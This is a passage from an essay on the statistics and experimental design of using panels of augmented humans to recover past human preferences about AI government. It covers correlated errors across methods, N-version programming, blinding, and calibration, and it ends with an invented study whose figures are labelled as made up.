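If Ben had used a different augmentation method from Ana, a fault in her implant would be no reason to doubt his judgement of her. The same is true of their reports about original preferences. Twelve users of one implant may agree on something false because of a single artifact. If users of four unrelated methods did so, artifacts could explain it only if four separate ones happened to favour the same answer.

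In the worked example of a unanimous panel, where the method had a 10% chance of making everyone report X, twelve matching reports had a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. Now suppose three people use each of four methods, and whether one method has an artifact is independent of whether the others do. Three matching reports from a single method have a ratio of 5.2, and multiplying the four ratios gives about 750 for all twelve reports.

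Almost all of this gain depends on the artifacts being separate. If there is also a 1% chance that something makes the users of every method report X, the ratio falls from 750 to about 11.

### Twenty people and four artifacts

The same comparison applies to averages. In the earlier example on the 100-point scale, the artifact had a standard deviation of 6 and individual errors had a standard deviation of 12, so the average of twenty people using one method had a standard error of 6.6.

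If five people use each of four methods, averaging the four artifacts reduces their variance from 36 to 36/4 = 9. The individual errors still contribute 144/20 = 7.2, so the standard error is √16.2, or about 4.0.

The artifacts may also be related. If any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the average of *m* artifacts has a variance of

36 × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) ÷ *m*

With four methods and a correlation of 0.5, this is 22.5. Adding the 7.2 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.4, so more than half of the improvement is lost.

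| Methods | People on each | Standard error, unrelated artifacts | Standard error, artifacts correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |

If the artifacts were unrelated, the error would keep shrinking as investigators added more methods and people, but with a correlation of 0.5 between them, it could never fall below 4.2.

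Using several methods also makes some of the shared error visible. Investigators with only one method can't see its artifact, but with four they can see how far the four groups' averages differ. If the artifacts are unrelated, a standard error calculated from these differences will typically be about 4.0, which is correct. If the artifacts are correlated at 0.5, the same calculation typically gives about 3.4, although the real figure is 5.4, because error common to all four methods doesn't show up as a difference between them. In either case, a single estimate could be badly wrong because it is based on only four averages.

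### Measuring one trait in several ways

Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat agreement between maximally similar methods as reliability and agreement between maximally different methods as validity. They regard independence as a matter of degree, so no sharp line separates reliability from validity.

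Campbell and Fiske argue that every score reflects both the trait and the way of measuring it. To separate these, researchers need to measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Two measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree, and more closely than measurements of different traits by the same method do. Much of the published data that Campbell and Fiske examined failed this test.

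| Subjects | Different traits, same method | Same trait, different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolchildren | 0.74 (courtesy and honesty, from classmates' ratings) | 0.13 (courtesy, from classmates' ratings and a word-association test) |
| Laboratory animals | 0.87 (hunger and thirst, from an activity wheel) | 0.48 (hunger, from an activity wheel and an obstruction box) |
| People's attitudes to authority | 0.64 (father and boss, from interviews) | 0.40 (father) and −0.10 (boss), from interviews and a checklist |

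Classmates who thought a child was courteous usually thought the child was honest too, but their ratings barely predicted the result of the other courtesy test. They may have been rating how much they liked the child. The checklist showed no sign of a general attitude to authority, though someone who saw only the interviews about fathers and bosses could have concluded that people have one.

An implant panel and a drug panel could each estimate how much people in thirty countries valued freedom and privacy in the past. If the implant gave its users a flattering picture of some countries, the implant panel's estimates for freedom and privacy would rise and fall together from country to country, and the drug panel's estimates would follow a different pattern. It would be more encouraging if the two panels' estimates for freedom matched each other better than the implant panel's estimates for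 freedom matched its estimates for privacy.

This approach would miss an artifact that added ten points to every country, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. Investigators would also have to compare the two panels' average answers to notice it. If both methods added the same ten points, neither check would reveal the error. Campbell and Fiske concede that when methods overlap, researchers can perhaps hope only for evidence that measurements of a trait share something beyond what the methods share.

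The philosopher William Wimsatt developed the idea into a general account of scientific evidence, published in 1981 in a volume honouring Campbell. In his *robustness analysis*, researchers look for results that stay the same across independent ways of measuring or deriving them, and try to explain where the results stop agreeing. He warned that results can seem robust when they aren't. For example, various mathematical models had implied that natural selection between groups of organisms is too weak to matter much. The biologist Michael Wade found that these models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

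### When more varied evidence confirms less

The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy is the claim that varied evidence gives more support than repetitive evidence. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* that it has exceptions. In their model, an instrument either is perfectly reliable or gives random results, and nobody knows which.

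We can apply this to a question with five possible answers. Suppose each new augmentation method has a 10% chance of giving its users access to what humans originally wanted. If it doesn't, each user picks an answer at random, and reports X a fifth of the time. Two matching reports of X from the same method then have a likelihood ratio of

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2²) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2²) ≈ 3.8

One report of X from each of two methods has a ratio of only

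((0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2))² ≈ 2.4

The two people who share a method are more convincing because random answers seldom match, so their agreement suggests that the method works. With two methods, each report is supported only by its own method, which is probably useless. This exception holds only when the methods are unpromising and chance matches are rare. On a yes-or-no question where random answers split evenly, two reports from different methods are always better evidence than two from the same method.

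Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that an unreliable source may be systematically biased instead of random, and shows that variety then helps after all. In the five-answer example, suppose that a failed method gives all its users the same answer, which has a one in five chance of being X. A second report from the same method then adds nothing, so the ratio for the pair drops from 3.8 to 1.6, while two reports from different methods still give 2.4.

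A shared artifact is a bias of this kind, so Hartmann and Bovens' exception isn't a good reason to keep a whole panel on one implant. The exception is more relevant if failed augmentation leaves people confused in different ways. Claveau also found exceptions for partly independent sources, although whether these occur seems to depend on how one measures partial independence. Osimani and Landes (2023) note in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* that in both models, an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information. A real augmentation method might impair people's access to their old preferences without destroying it, so neither model is likely to fit exactly.

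### Programs that fail together

Nobody has compared reports from several strong augmentation methods, but engineers have measured something similar in software. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and a computer runs all the versions at once and takes the majority's output as the answer. Its supporters hoped that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

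Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Twenty-seven students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked alone from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

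Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, given how often each one failed. They did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Distance between the teams didn't prevent shared faults. All the common faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One of these faults was in code to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. The students checked whether the angle between the points was 0° and forgot that it could also be 180°.

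Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual development methods, inadequate testing and the small size of the problem. They contrasted it with their own study, where they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults in unrelated parts of the code can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson could find no evidence that their critics had tested whether failures were independent. The critics' 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which gave the teams less freedom to write different programs.

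Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument. They report that a NASA group tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics preferred, and reached the same conclusion as they did. One of the critics, John Kelly, was in the group. Eckhardt and colleagues describe the experiment in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

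Voting can still reduce failures. In the original experiment, a single program failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, while groups of three that voted failed on about 0.004%. Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting can be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, and they cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs.

AI systems have since made it easier to produce more versions and vary them in more ways. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. In 146 pairs, the programs were written in different languages and both failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the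 same inputs. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, which changing the language did not correct. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, give some idea of which differences matter. They collected programs from twelve AI models for 224 problems and compared the improvement from voting with the improvement possible if the programs failed independently. Groups of five programs by the same model achieved 24% of the possible improvement, and groups that mixed models achieved 44%. Varying the wording of the instructions made almost no difference.

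### Questions that are hard for everyone

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained mathematically why teams who never communicate can still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. Two separate teams both fail on that input with probability θ², so across all inputs

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

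If the teams failed independently, there would be only the first term. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose each program fails 10% of the time on 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest, so it fails on one input in a thousand overall. Two programs then fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent, in which case they would fail together on one input in a million.

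Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different development methods, which may find different inputs hard. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the failure probabilities under the two methods, then

P(both fail) = mean of θ₁ × mean of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the two methods fail together less often than independent programs would. The table shows this for two methods when 1% of inputs are hard under each.

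| Share of one method's hard inputs that are also hard for the other | Inputs per million on which both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| Half | 50 |
| 1%, as chance would produce | 1 |
| None | 0 |

So the methods can be equally good on average and still make an excellent or a useless combination.

A drug might distort memories of strong emotions while an implant distorts opinions about machines. Their users would then make mistakes about different preferences, and investigators could have some confidence in an answer on which both groups agreed. But whichever method people used, they would probably find it hard to work out what humans would have wanted from a kind of government that didn't exist. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs' failures coincided even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. For augmented people, the inputs are questions. If people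 are similar to programs in this way, different augmentation methods will help least with the questions furthest from what anybody had considered.

### What makes two methods different

Two brands of implant that stimulate the same brain area in the same way are nearly the same method, as are two doses of the same drug.

Even a difference in mechanism isn't always enough. A pill and an electrode act on the brain in different ways, but if both strengthen the system that makes ideas feel familiar, their users could mistake the same new ideas for old ones. Investigators would also want methods that target different systems. This is hard to arrange, since any method that improves thinking probably has to affect some of the same systems.

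Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists adult gene editing and germline engineering separately, but both would rely on genetic variants that correlate with intelligence, so any side effect of those variants on people's values could appear in both groups. The survey also separates methods that copy what nature already does, such as these two, from methods that people have to work out for themselves, such as better habits of thought. Including people augmented by each kind of method would probably make the artifacts less similar. But Benson-Tilsen considers brain training and mind-enhancing drugs far too weak for his purposes, so a panel augmented by varied methods might combine a few greatly augmented people with others who are hardly augmented.

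Developers can also make methods more alike. Suppose one company builds all four and adjusts each until its users give answers the staff consider wise. Even if the methods started with unrelated artifacts, they would all end up biased towards the staff's idea of wisdom. Separate companies could create a shared bias in the same way if they used the same test of good judgement. If the companies send all their users to the same trainers, the trainers' vocabulary and expectations could also influence every group.

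It would be hard to prove that the methods are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written life-critical programs fail independently, because the reliability they require is too high to measure. With augmentation, the obstacle is instead that different methods might often mislead their users in the same way, and nobody would know which shared answers were mistakes without calibration questions.

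### What every method leaves in common

People augmented by different methods can still share some errors that come from being human. For example, people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. The political scientist Gregory Markus reported in 1986 that when Americans recalled political views they had expressed nine years earlier, their answers resembled their current views more than their original ones. If four methods all made people friendlier to machines, this bias could lead all four groups to report that they had always been friendly to machines.

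The methods might well have that effect, because they all aim to make people smarter. Someone who thinks much faster than any politician may find human government exasperating, whether an implant or a drug made them faster. Augmented people might also expect to have more influence under government by AI than under the present system. These effects come from successful augmentation itself, so adding more successful methods wouldn't average them out.

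All the groups will also answer the same question. "Would you have wanted an AI to run the government if it did the job better?" leaves open what counts as better and whether citizens could change their minds later. If most people assume citizens could, they may all say yes to something the investigators didn't mean. Ron and colleagues traced some of their programs' failures to an ambiguity in the specification. Investigators can at least ask the question in several ways, which is much easier than inventing another augmentation method. They can also keep the groups apart and give some people a sham procedure, but the groups will still come from the same society and have read much of the same history.

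### When only one method works

We would expect several good methods to agree, but there may be only one good method. Perhaps the implant gives its users access to their original preferences, while a drug, gene editing and mental training leave people with persuasive guesses. The other three groups could then outvote the implant users.

Averaging a good method with worse ones can also increase the error. Suppose the implant has no artifact, and the other three methods have unrelated artifacts with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error would be 5.4 for the average of the five implant users, but 9.1 for the average of all twenty people. If the other artifacts had a standard deviation of only 6, including those people would reduce the error from 5.4 to 3.7. So adding a different method helps only if it is reasonably good. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, groups of five programs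 from a single AI model solved 94% of problems, compared with 91% for mixed groups, even though the single-model groups gained less from voting. This may be because the strongest models supplied more of the programs in the single-model groups.

If investigators don't know which method works, agreement across all of them is more valuable than a majority. Suppose they know that one of four methods gives access to a common preference, and that each of the others is equally likely to lead its users to X or Y. If all four groups report X, X must be true, because one of those groups used the working method. But if three groups report Y and one reports X, Y is only 75% probable, since any of the four methods could be the one that works.

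In practice, investigators wouldn't know that any of the methods worked. If they thought there was a 90% chance that one did, four matching groups would have a likelihood ratio of 19. At 50%, the ratio would be 3.

When the groups disagree, each could claim, as mystics do, to see something the others can't. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann model the two remedies that Broad's comparisons suggested, calibrating an instrument and finding theoretical support for its reliability. Either could give investigators a reason to prefer the implant, as long as they choose it before they know what its users will say. If they choose it afterwards because its users gave the most sensible answer, they are screening reports again, but now they accept or reject all of a method's reports together.

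## Isolated panels and controls

Investigators with only one method can still learn something about why its users agree. They can change who meets whom, who receives the method, and what people expect from it, and each change tests a different explanation.

| Control | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping users apart | Mutual influence | Selection and any effect of the method |
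| Random assignment from a broad pool, with every dropout counted | Shared selection | Influence and any effect of the method |
| Sham treatment, waiting groups, varied doses, reversal | Whether the method changes people's reports | Whether it makes them more accurate |
| Opposite suggestions to different groups | Whether the setting supplied the answer | Whether the method supplied it |
| Calibration questions | Accuracy about the recorded past | Accuracy about what nobody recorded |

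### Keeping users apart

Isolation has to start at recruitment, since Ana and Ben could influence each other in the waiting room. Each user needs a separate trainer, and the trainers shouldn't share information. Each user writes down an answer with reasons, and a third party seals it. The users meet only after that, to discuss the question and then answer it again in private.

Investigators should keep the answers from both before and after the discussion. Suppose five of the twelve implant users say in their sealed reports that they would have wanted an AI to run the government if it did the job better, and all twelve say so after talking. The discussion produced the unanimity, perhaps through good arguments, but investigators shouldn't count the result as twelve separate reports. If eleven had already said so before meeting anybody, mutual influence is a poor explanation for their agreement.

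The sealed reports would still reveal little about the implant, because it remains a common cause of what everyone reports. The balance sheets that misled Dietrich and Spiekermann's isolated economic advisers were a common cause in the same way.

Isolation is also hard to maintain for a year. If Ana gives an interview about what she learned from the implant, the other eleven will probably read it. Investigators could collect sealed reports every month and check whether the answers changed after the interview. The early reports would come from people still getting used to their implants, so investigators would need to compare them with the later ones rather than rely on them alone.

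### Counting everybody

To test for selection, researchers can recruit as broadly as possible and randomly assign who gets the implant. In a large enough study, the people with and without it will have wanted much the same things beforehand, so selection is unlikely to explain a big difference in their later reports.

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable with each other, but the participants may still not be typical of the people who applied. Yngwe, Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, started with 748 candidates from online adverts and ended up with 35 patients. They excluded anyone who had taken psychedelics before, which avoids a bias that affects many such trials. They then randomly assigned 17 patients to psilocybin and 18 to niacin, a vitamin. Both groups may differ a lot from the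 other 713 candidates.

Investigators also have to count the people who leave. Yngwe and colleagues kept patients in their assigned groups for the main analysis, including 13 who began taking antidepressants during the year, and had final questionnaires from 33 of the 35. An implant programme might lose a much larger share of its participants. Suppose 100 people receive an implant, 30 have it removed and stop answering, and 63 of the remaining 70 (90%) report X. The figure for all 100 would be 63% if the missing people would all have denied X, and 93% if they would all have reported it. Investigators who can't find the missing people should give this range.

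They can also question people who refused the operation. These people are unaugmented, so they can describe what they want now and don't have to reconstruct what they wanted before an operation. If their answers are very different from the panel's, the panel is a poor guide to what humans in general wanted.

### Sham treatment and failed blinding

People's opinions can change over a year without any augmentation. A waiting group, whose members will get the implant later, shows how much. But its members haven't had an operation or a year of attention from staff, and they don't believe that something has already improved their minds. A *sham* treatment gives people all three without the active part of the method.

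*Evidence and sources of placebo effects in transcranial direct current stimulation* reports an experiment in which people practised a spatial memory task with weak electrical stimulation of the brain, sham stimulation or no device. Both groups that used a device improved more than the group that didn't, and active stimulation had no effect of its own. If the researchers had compared active stimulation only with no device, they might have credited the current with a benefit that seems to have come from people's expectations.

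This comparison worked because of *blinding*: the participants couldn't tell which kind of stimulation they had received. Blinding often fails with powerful drugs. When Yngwe and colleagues asked patients a year after treatment whether they had taken psilocybin or niacin, 32 of the 33 who answered guessed correctly. Some may have worked it out from whether they had recovered, but they probably knew on the day they took it. About ninety minutes after the dose, the psilocybin group rated the intensity of the experience at 7.1 out of 10 on average, and the niacin group at 1.2. Even the rater who scored the patients' depression guessed correctly for 27 of 34 after eight days.

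Other trials have had the same problem. Giroday (2026), in *Psychedelics ‘promising but not prime time,’ say researchers*, describes a review of 112 randomised trials, only 33 of which checked whether blinding had worked. In trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca, blinding had failed for more than 90% of participants.

*Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* (Williams, Barnett and Szigeti, 2026) found that patients in trials of ordinary antidepressants improved by 1.3 points more on a depression scale when they knew what they were taking. Psychedelic trials showed no clear difference, presumably because patients in the supposedly blind trials also knew what they were taking. The comparison included only eight psychedelic trials, with 249 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

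Vanderijst, Faillie and colleagues (2026) object that imperfect blinding isn't specific to psychedelics, and suspect a double standard. They have a point, because according to *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, only 2–7% of trials in pain research and psychiatry report whether blinding worked, and it fails in about half of those that check.

*A Tragedy of Errors*, a review of psychedelic treatment for alcohol problems, argues that blinding is misguided because the conscious experience is probably what changes people's behaviour. It compares the treatment to disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink, which deters them only if they know they are taking it. An effect that depends on what patients experience or know may be good enough for treating a drinking problem, but Ana's belief that she has become wiser could change her account of the past without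 making it more accurate.

Blinding would be even harder with strong augmentation. People who became much smarter would notice, and sham patients would notice that they hadn't. Researchers can make guessing harder. Participants in *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose* were told that they might receive a placebo or any of five drugs, but they received only psilocybin or a placebo. Low doses are also harder to detect. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, participants identified 20 micrograms of LSD more often than chance, but not 10 micrograms. But a dose too weak to notice may also be too weak to change what people report.

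A better sham for an implant might be another implant with a noticeable benefit of its own, such as sharper hearing. Investigators could also hide the question instead of the treatment. Users would know they are augmented but would not learn that they will be asked about government by AI until they write their sealed reports.

Varying the dose or reversing the method avoids the need for a separate sham group. If doses are assigned at random and reports of X become more common as the dose rises, the method is probably affecting the reports. If Ana reports X when her implant is on and denies it when it is off, that is stronger evidence of an effect, especially if neither she nor the interviewer knows the setting. But we would expect both results whether the implant biased her or helped her recognise wishes she otherwise couldn't. If she keeps reporting X with the implant off, she may simply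 remember having said it.

### Telling different groups opposite things

In *The nature of hypnosis*, Orne (1959) showed how an experimenter can create a shared symptom. He gave two matched psychology classes the same lecture and demonstration of hypnosis, except that in one class the hypnotised demonstrators' dominant hands went rigid while their other hands stayed limp, which doesn't normally happen under hypnosis. Volunteers from both classes later underwent hypnosis. The hypnotist didn't know which class they had attended or which hand they wrote with, so he couldn't have hinted at the expected result.

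Five of the nine volunteers from the first class showed the one-handed rigidity, and none of the nine from the second did. If Orne had tested only the first class, he could have mistaken the rigidity for a natural feature of hypnosis. Three volunteers from the second class went rigid in both hands, probably because the repeated testing for rigidity suggested it to them.

Orne used the term *demand characteristics* for the cues in an experiment that reveal what the experimenter hopes to find. He found that people are reluctant to admit noticing such cues, because they know they are supposed to be naive. Asking the implant users whether anyone influenced them would therefore be a weak check.

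In *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement*, Winkler and Hermann (2019) gave 50 adults the same nasal spray of sesame oil and a trace of chilli extract. Half believed it was modafinil and would make them more alert, and half believed it was an allergy drug that would make them less alert. Another 25 people got no spray. Those who expected the stimulant rated the change in their performance 1.16 standard deviations more favourably than those who expected the allergy drug, but the groups didn't differ in how their scores on attention tests changed. People's reports about their former preferences seem more like these ratings than like the test scores, so expectations may influence them just as easily.

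The implant's trainers could tell one randomly chosen group that the implant usually uncovers a wish for less human control, and another that it usually uncovers a wish for more. If both groups reported X equally often, the trainers' suggestions wouldn't explain those reports. If each group reported what its trainers told it to expect, the answers would have come from the suggestions, though the implant might still have made people more suggestible.

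Investigators would also need a group that received neither suggestion, because people sometimes react against what they think an experimenter wants. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 52 studies that manipulated what participants knew about the researchers' hypothesis. On average, participants' responses shifted slightly towards the hypothesis, by 0.21 standard deviations. But the effects varied so much that the shift in a new study could plausibly range from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it.

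### Sealed answers from before the operation

Investigators need calibration questions to test directly whether the reports are accurate, because none of these controls does so. *Expert Elicitation* describes a method in which experts answer calibration questions from their own field alongside questions that nobody can yet answer. Investigators then give more weight to the experts who did well on the calibration questions.

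The most relevant calibration questions for an augmented panel are about the members' own earlier choices. Before the operation, Ana might divide a real sum of money between charities, or decide whether to pay extra for a human doctor instead of software. A third party seals the record, and she keeps no copy. A year later, she tries to say what she chose. The sham group does the same, and strangers guess each person's choices knowing only their age and job. The results are evidence that the implant helps only if its users are more accurate than both the sham group and the strangers.

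*Learning from the past?* describes a similar comparison without augmentation. Researchers in Germany asked people about the pandemic in 2020, and at the end of 2022 asked them to recall their answers. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how much they had worried about the virus and trusted science, while unvaccinated people tended to underestimate both. The distortion was strongest in people who identified strongly with their vaccination status. Each group therefore had its own shared error about the past, which the researchers could detect only by checking the original answers. If implant users come to see augmentation as part of their identity, they might distort their memories to fit that identity.

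The error may also be largest in the people whom augmentation changes most. *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* cites a finding that the more people's view of an event has changed, the more they misremember how they felt at the time.

Good calibration scores would only partly support the implant, because remembering a choice is different from working out what one would have wanted. An implant could improve Ana's memory of paying for the human doctor and still bias her judgment of how her old self would have weighed arguments she had never heard.

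For a somewhat more direct test, investigators could ask the sham group to spend a week discussing an unfamiliar proposal, and ask the implant users to predict what the group will conclude. This tests whether augmented people can still work out how unaugmented people would think something through. But the sham group can check only conclusions that unaugmented people can reach in a week.

### An invented study with two methods

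Suppose investigators randomly assign 500 volunteers to five groups of 100. Two groups use method A and two use method B. For each method, the members of one group are isolated from each other, and the other group is divided into ten mixed panels of ten people who train together and talk freely. The fifth group gets a sham treatment, also in isolation. A year later, all 500 answer the question about government by AI. All the figures are made up.

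| Group | Share who report X |
|---|---|
| Method A, isolated | 90% |
| Method A, mixed | 90% |
| Method B, isolated | 50% |
| Method B, mixed | 50% |
| Sham | 52% |

Under method A, 90% of the people who never met each other report X, so mutual influence can't be the main reason X is so common. Allowing for chance, contact could have raised or lowered the share who report X by up to about eight points.

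Influence may still have made each mixed panel more uniform. If everyone copied their panel's leader and nine of the ten leaders favoured X, nine panels would be unanimous for X and one unanimous against it, and the overall share favouring X would still be 90%. If people answered separately, only three or four of the ten panels would normally be unanimous for X. The investigators should therefore examine how the answers differ between panels as well as the average.

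Selection doesn't explain the difference either, since participants were assigned to treatments at random. Taking part in a study doesn't explain it, because the sham group did that too. Only half of method B's users report X. If method B also makes people noticeably smarter, its users know they are augmented, so knowing this isn't enough to produce the result.

Something about method A must therefore make people report X. It may be an artifact that makes them friendlier to machines, or A may let them recognise an original preference that B's users and the sham group can't. We would expect the same five percentages in both cases, so neither this study nor a repeat with 5,000 people could show which explanation is right.

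If the question is about each person's own past, the 38-point difference between reports under method A and under sham shows that many people are wrong. Random assignment should have put about the same share of people who really wanted X in every group, so the shares of mistaken people in these two groups must add up to at least about 38%. In at least one of them, about 19% or more of the people must be mistaken.

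Calibration scores could help the investigators judge whether A gives access or produces an artifact. Suppose that before treatment, everyone also made twenty real choices between a human adviser and a software one. The investigators start at even odds between access and an artifact. If A gives access, they think its users have a 0.9 probability of recalling these choices without exaggerating how often they picked the software. If A produces an artifact, they put that probability at 0.4, since the artifact might affect only judgements about hypothetical questions. If A's users pass this test, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, and the probability of access rises to 69%. If they fail, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, and the probability falls to 14%. Passing is weaker evidence than failing because an artifact could easily leave memories of real choices intact.

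If the investigators define an original preference as what people would have concluded after a week's discussion among themselves, they can measure it by giving the sham group that week. If 52% of the group still favour X afterwards, the 90% figure under method A is wrong by that definition, and a defender of A could only reply that ordinary people can't see the answer.

### What the controls cost

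The invented study needs 400 augmented people, but an early programme might have only twelve. With ten people in each group instead of 100, the same percentages would be consistent with contact having raised or lowered the share by about 25 points. Researchers in a small programme may therefore have to choose which explanation to test. I would put calibration questions first, because they need no extra participants and nobody can add them after the operation.

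Some methods rule out particular controls. Nobody can reverse germline engineering, and people whose parents chose it have no choices from before the change to seal. Sham brain surgery exposes healthy people to risk for no benefit to themselves. Researchers could instead give everyone the implant and switch on only half of the devices for the first year, but some people would then carry an implant they later decide never to use.

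Reversal makes consent especially difficult. Ana may agree before the operation that the investigators can switch her implant off for a month, then refuse once she has it. Holding her to the agreement would override her current wishes, but if everyone can withdraw, those who like the implant most may never take the test. Giving users opposite suggestions also raises a consent problem, since people can't fully consent to being deceived. Investigators could avoid lying by randomly assigning users to trainers who sincerely disagree about what the implant reveals.

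Isolation deprives users of the only people who understand what they are going through. The essay on superintelligent humans recommended cohorts partly to keep a lone person from going off in a strange direction, so isolation could increase one danger while investigators test for another. Isolation also keeps users from correcting each other's mistakes, which the people in the auditorium experiment did well. Sealing the first reports and then letting users talk in several separate groups would keep much of the benefit, but isolation before the first report could still be hard on them.

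### What to disclose

Anyone who reports that a panel agreed should also disclose:

- the exact question, and whether it was about each member's own past or about people in general
- how many people applied, started, left and answered, and which reports the staff rejected and why
- what the method was, who adjusted it, and whether its developers had a preferred answer
- when the members first met, who trained them, and how many gave the same answer before any discussion
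- what the sham or waiting group reported, and how many people in each group guessed their treatment
- calibration scores for every group, including the direction of the errors
- how likely the investigators thought it was, before they saw any answers, that the method would push everyone towards the same report
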